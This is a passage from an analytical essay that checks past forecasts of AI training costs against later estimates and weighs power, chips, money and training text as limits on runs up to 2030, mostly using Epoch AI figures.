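The sparse version would be cheaper to use than the dense one. Nesov starts from the $10 that Anthropic charges per million input tokens for Mythos 5, which he assumes has 1.3 trillion active parameters. He scales the price with the number of active parameters and adjusts for operations being 1.8 times cheaper on Rubin chips. He estimates that his 240-trillion-parameter model of 2028 would cost about $33 per million input tokens and $165 per million output tokens. By the same method, a model with 175 trillion parameters and a sparsity factor of 30 would cost about $25 per million input tokens.

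Perez's literal model, with all 175 trillion parameters active, would cost about $750 per million tokens read and, at the same five-to-one ratio, $3,750 per million written. Writing a 550-token page would cost about $2, a price Jones thought cheap in 2020. But a provider in 2028 would have to sell the dense model alongside a sparse model of the same size that cost a thirtieth as much.

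## Forecasts of money, chips, power and training text

A developer needs enough money, chips, electricity and text to train a larger model. In 2020, Jones estimated the cost of a thousandfold scale-up of GPT-3, and his figure can now be checked against cost estimates for real runs.

### The early budgets

In *Are we in an AI overhang?*, Jones used GPT-3's computing cost of about $5 million to estimate a price of roughly $1,000 per petaflop/s-day. He put a thousandfold run at a million petaflop/s-days, or $1 billion. He also calculated a minimum cost of $25 per petaflop/s-day from the price of Nvidia's gaming cards, but strongly suspected that other bottlenecks kept developers from reaching it.

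Grok 4's price per unit of compute was between the two. Epoch AI estimates that its training run cost $490 million, by multiplying 246 million H100-hours by a rental price of around $2 per hour. Adding the value the chips lost during the run to the cost of electricity gives the same total. The run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so it cost about $85 per petaflop/s-day. At this price, Jones's run would cost $85 million, and a run with a thousand times GPT-3's compute would cost about $310 million. Jones overestimated the cost by a factor of 3 to 12, so his conclusion that money would not stop anyone still holds. A run of 10^27 FLOP, the informal guess for the largest models of 2026, would cost about $1 billion.

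These prices cover only the final run and exclude wages. Epoch AI estimates that such runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute budget in 2024. In Epoch AI's breakdown of development costs for large models, staff account for 29% to 49%, hardware for 47% to 67% and energy for 2% to 6%.

*The AI Brick Wall* (Patel, 2023), a SemiAnalysis article, estimated the cost of training dense models on 20 tokens per parameter, using A100s rented at $1.50 an hour. A model with a trillion parameters would cost about $300 million. One with 10 trillion would also need ten times as much text, so it would cost about $30 billion and take a million A100s more than two years to train. Patel called that impractical and put the limit for dense models on the hardware of the time between the two sizes.

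The 10-trillion-parameter training run would take 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP. At Grok 4's price per FLOP, it would now cost about $12 billion, and the largest data centre of late 2026 could finish it in about eight months at 40% utilization. Nobody is known to have trained a dense model that large. If the guesses about Claude Mythos are right, Anthropic reached 10 trillion total parameters for roughly a tenth of that price by training a sparse model.

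A forecast from 2024 erred the other way. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted training costs of $10 billion and $100 billion over "2025, 2026, maybe 2027", according to ITPro. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive run in Epoch's records up to July 2026, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4. Developers may not have disclosed a more expensive run, but a $10 billion run would cost ten times as much as any outside estimate.

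### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI studied whether the compute used in the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, when it would reach about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, roughly 640,000 times GPT-3's. For each possible obstacle, it estimated the supply in 2030 and the share one developer could put into a single run, then converted the result to FLOP. It gave every input a range and sampled many combinations, linking inputs that would probably move together, such as growth in chip production and growth in power. It assumed that a run would last two to nine months and that one developer could get 10% to 40% of the supply of chips or power.

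| Resource | Supply for one run in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 1 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power, several sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Text, images and video | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | Not a supply | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 |

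An H100-equivalent is the amount of hardware that matches one H100's peak speed. The estimate in the latency row is based on the same sequential delays as the latency wall, but it uses longer runs and batches of at least 60 million tokens, and it includes the delay of sending messages between servers.

The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s. At 1,700 watts each, including cooling and other equipment, they needed 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would do 5,000 times as much arithmetic. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit numbers to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama, or 6 gigawatts.

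Epoch AI expected US data centre capacity to grow from 40 gigawatts to 90 by 2030, with 60 going to other uses and 30 to AI. If the leading company had a third of the AI capacity and put 80% of its share into one run, it would have 8 gigawatts, so the central forecast for power is only just enough for the run. The forecast supply of chips exceeded the need by a wider margin, since the run needs almost 20 million H100-equivalents and the median forecast was 100 million. Epoch AI therefore concluded that power would probably be the first limit and chips the second.

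The order is tentative, because the researchers also thought power might be easier to expand. Companies can build gas and solar plants in under two years, and by 2030 paying for them would add about 40% to the cost of the chips. But new transmission lines take about ten years, and new plants have recently waited five years for a grid connection.

### Power and chips in 2026

The largest training runs are in line with Epoch AI's projection. Fourfold annual growth from 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024 gives 8 × 10^26 in 2026, close to estimates for that year's largest models.

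Single sites are ahead of the forecast. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first in early November, with 1,037 megawatts for its computing equipment. A later version of Epoch AI's database ranks SpaceX's Colossus 2 first, with 1,246 megawatts and 1.475 million H100-equivalents. These estimates come from satellite images and permits, and about one in five is wrong by more than a factor of 1.4, so the ranking is unreliable. Including cooling, Colossus 2 draws up to about 1.7 gigawatts, which is already within the range forecast for 2030. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 megawatts of computing equipment in 2028.

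National supply also looks less tight than it did. The 99 sites in the database have a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts including cooling, most of it in the United States, while the study expected 30 gigawatts for all American AI in 2030. The database is also incomplete. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that the 86 sites it covered in September held 44% of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI alone had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and internally forecasts more than 10 in 2027. Most of the 2026 figures come from the same institute as the forecast, so they are not an independent check, but OpenAI disclosed its own figure for 2025.

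Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents in total by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier. The median forecast for 2030 implies a world stock of roughly 400 million, which would require growth of only 1.8 times a year after 2025. Broadcom shipped Google TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

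The 2024 study named two weak points in production, the packaging step that joins processors to their memory and the memory itself. Epoch AI found that both limited output in 2025, while the processors did not. High-bandwidth memory now accounts for 63% of an AI chip's component cost, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Developers who want more bandwidth per chip to get around the limits on data movement are therefore competing for the scarcest component.

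### Spending

The 2030 study left open whether anyone would pay for a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP. At Grok 4's price per FLOP, it would cost nearly $200 billion. If computation per dollar keeps growing 1.35-fold each year, the cost falls to about $45 billion by 2030. Epoch AI reports that chip rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026, so that decline is not guaranteed.

Compared with recent spending, $45 billion is large but no longer implausible. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and OpenAI committed to about $50 billion for all of 2026. Either company would have to put a year's worth of its current compute budget into one run. If final runs stayed at a tenth of research compute, as at OpenAI in 2024, the total research compute budget would be about $450 billion. I expect developers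 would raise that share before they spent that much, but they need experiments to know what to train.

The investment that pays for chips is growing more slowly than the largest training runs. The biggest cloud companies invested $156 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and are on track to invest about $770 billion over the year and more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Their investment is growing about 70% a year and was on course to exceed their operating cash flow by the end of 2026.

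Leading AI developers' compute has grown faster than the world's because they have taken a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, a 20% share becomes 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. After that they can grow only as fast as total production, and continuing to quadruple would require more than doubling worldwide investment every year from a base near $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI sharply accelerates economic growth. A lack of money could therefore end fourfold growth around the end of the decade, even with enough power and chips.

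### Training text

Jones did not expect text to be a limit, and for a thousandfold run he was right. At 20 tokens per parameter, training a dense model with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute takes 32 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens after duplicates are removed, with a range of 100 trillion to 3,000 trillion. FineWeb, a public dataset, discarded about 85% of its raw text, and a filter that strict would still leave about 75 trillion tokens.

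Larger runs reach the limit of the text supply, and sparse models reach it much sooner. The table uses the same two ratios of text to active parameters as before.

| Training compute | Dense model, 20 tokens per parameter | Sparse model, 240 tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 58 trillion tokens | 200 trillion |
| 10^28 FLOP | 180 trillion | 630 trillion |
| 2 × 10^29 FLOP | 820 trillion | 2,800 trillion |

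One pass over the whole indexed web would support a training run of about 8 × 10^28 FLOP for a dense model but only 6 × 10^27 for a sparse one. With the 200 trillion distinct tokens that Nesov assumes, the sparse limit falls to 10^27 FLOP, which the largest models may already have reached.

Images and video could add about 400 trillion tokens, assuming 22 tokens per image or second of video. Epoch AI considers that rate an extremely rough guess, with a range of 2 to 290. It is also uncertain whether these tokens would improve a model's command of language.

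Developers can also train on the same text several times. The simplest law treats each pass as worth a fixed fraction δ of the one before, so that k passes over n tokens count as

n × (1 + δ + δ² + … + δ^(k−1))

fresh tokens. However many passes the developer adds, the total never exceeds n/(1 − δ). With δ at 0.8, four passes count as 2.95 and the ceiling is 5. The largest run that a supply of text can support grows with the square of the supply, so tripling the effective text allows nine times the compute. A sparse run could then reach about 6 × 10^28 FLOP on web text alone.

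*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarizes the earlier experiments as showing that a few passes over the same text work nearly as well as fresh text, with returns falling sharply afterwards. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) likewise builds its law around a ceiling on effective text. Even a ceiling may be optimistic, because in the experiments of *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), loss started to rise after too many passes over the same text rather than levelling off.

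*Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) proves for linear regression that the number of useful passes grows with the amount of data, which is a hopeful sign for very large runs. But linear regression is a far simpler problem than language modelling, and nobody has published a test with hundreds of trillions of tokens. Epoch's illustration of how text, images and video could together reach 20,000 trillion tokens, the top of its range, assumes ten full passes, which looks optimistic.

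Models can also write training text. Epoch AI reasoned that an existing model that works step by step, using ten times the usual compute per token, can write as well as a model trained with ten times its compute. Generating the text for that larger model would then take about as much compute as training it. If this works, developers could overcome a shortage of text by doubling their compute. Generated text works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI left it out of its ranges because research on it was new and the evidence mixed. One risk it listed is that a model trained largely on such text might get worse.

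### How long a run should last

A developer short of chips or power can train for longer, up to the nine-month limit mentioned earlier, which follows from a short calculation. Suppose a developer has T years until a deadline, starts after s years, and keeps the tools available at the start. If a dollar buys g times as much effective computation each year, the work done by the deadline is proportional to

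g^s × (T − s)

A training run with a fixed deadline gets the most done if it lasts 1/ln(g) years, where g is the combined yearly improvement in algorithms and chips. Epoch AI's central estimates are that algorithms get 3 times better a year and chips get 1.35 times cheaper for the same work, so g is 4.05 and the best length is 8.6 months. With a deadline two years away, waiting 15 months and then training until the deadline gets more than twice as much done as starting immediately.

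Nearly all of this comes from algorithms. If only chips improved, the best run would last more than three years. The formula also assumes that nothing changes once training starts, but Epoch AI thinks developers can add new chips partway through with some engineering effort.

Faster progress in algorithms would shorten training runs and make data movement a more serious problem. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, the best run length would drop to 4.6 months. The power and chip ceilings shrink in proportion to the length of the run, so they would fall to about half. The bandwidth and latency ceilings shrink with the square of the length, so they would fall to less than a third.

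### The ceilings on one scale

| Ceiling | FLOP | Multiple of GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Web text read once, sparse model | 6 × 10^27 | 20,000 |
| Data movement, H100 servers, three months | 2 × 10^28 | 64,000 |
| Power in 2030, several sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 64,000 to 6 million |
| Web text read once, dense model | 8 × 10^28 | 250,000 |
| Chips in 2030 | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 320,000 to 16 million |
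| Data movement, 72-chip racks, three months | 3 × 10^30 | 10 million |
| Latency, Epoch AI's estimate | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 | 10 million to 320 million |

If developers had stayed with servers of eight H100s, data movement would have started to leave chips partly idle at about the largest size the low power forecast allows. On racks of 72 chips, by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula, text is the first limit unless developers repeat or generate it, followed by power and money. The chip supply would become a limit at about the same size as bandwidth only if manufacturers did far better than the median forecast.

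That order depends mainly on how well the formula describes real clusters. Extrapolating from ByteDance's measurements suggested that the formula's limit for A100s is about 50 times too high. The same error for racks would lower their limit to 6 × 10^28 FLOP, in the lower part of the power range, and data movement could then limit training before electricity does. Faster growth in useful batch sizes, which several groups have measured in small models, would raise the limit.

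Splitting a training run across several sites can give it more power, but the bandwidth between sites then also limits the run. Epoch AI calculated that with a single 51-terabit switch per site, exchanging the gradients of a 16-trillion-parameter model takes about 5 seconds per step, which caps a 300-day run at 3 × 10^28 FLOP. Developers can install many switches in parallel, and with the faster switches expected by 2030, the cap rises to between 3 × 10^29 and 2 × 10^31 FLOP. Most of that range is above what the power forecast allows.

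Of Perez's two possible models, the sparse one falls within these limits and the dense one exceeds them. The sparse one, at Nesov's 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP, would cost about $13 billion at Grok 4's price. It needs repeated or generated text but no more power than the largest sites already have. The dense one, at about 4 × 10^30 FLOP, would cost around $800 billion even after five more years of falling chip prices. It would also draw about 110 gigawatts, more than the study's 2030 forecast for all data centres in the United States.
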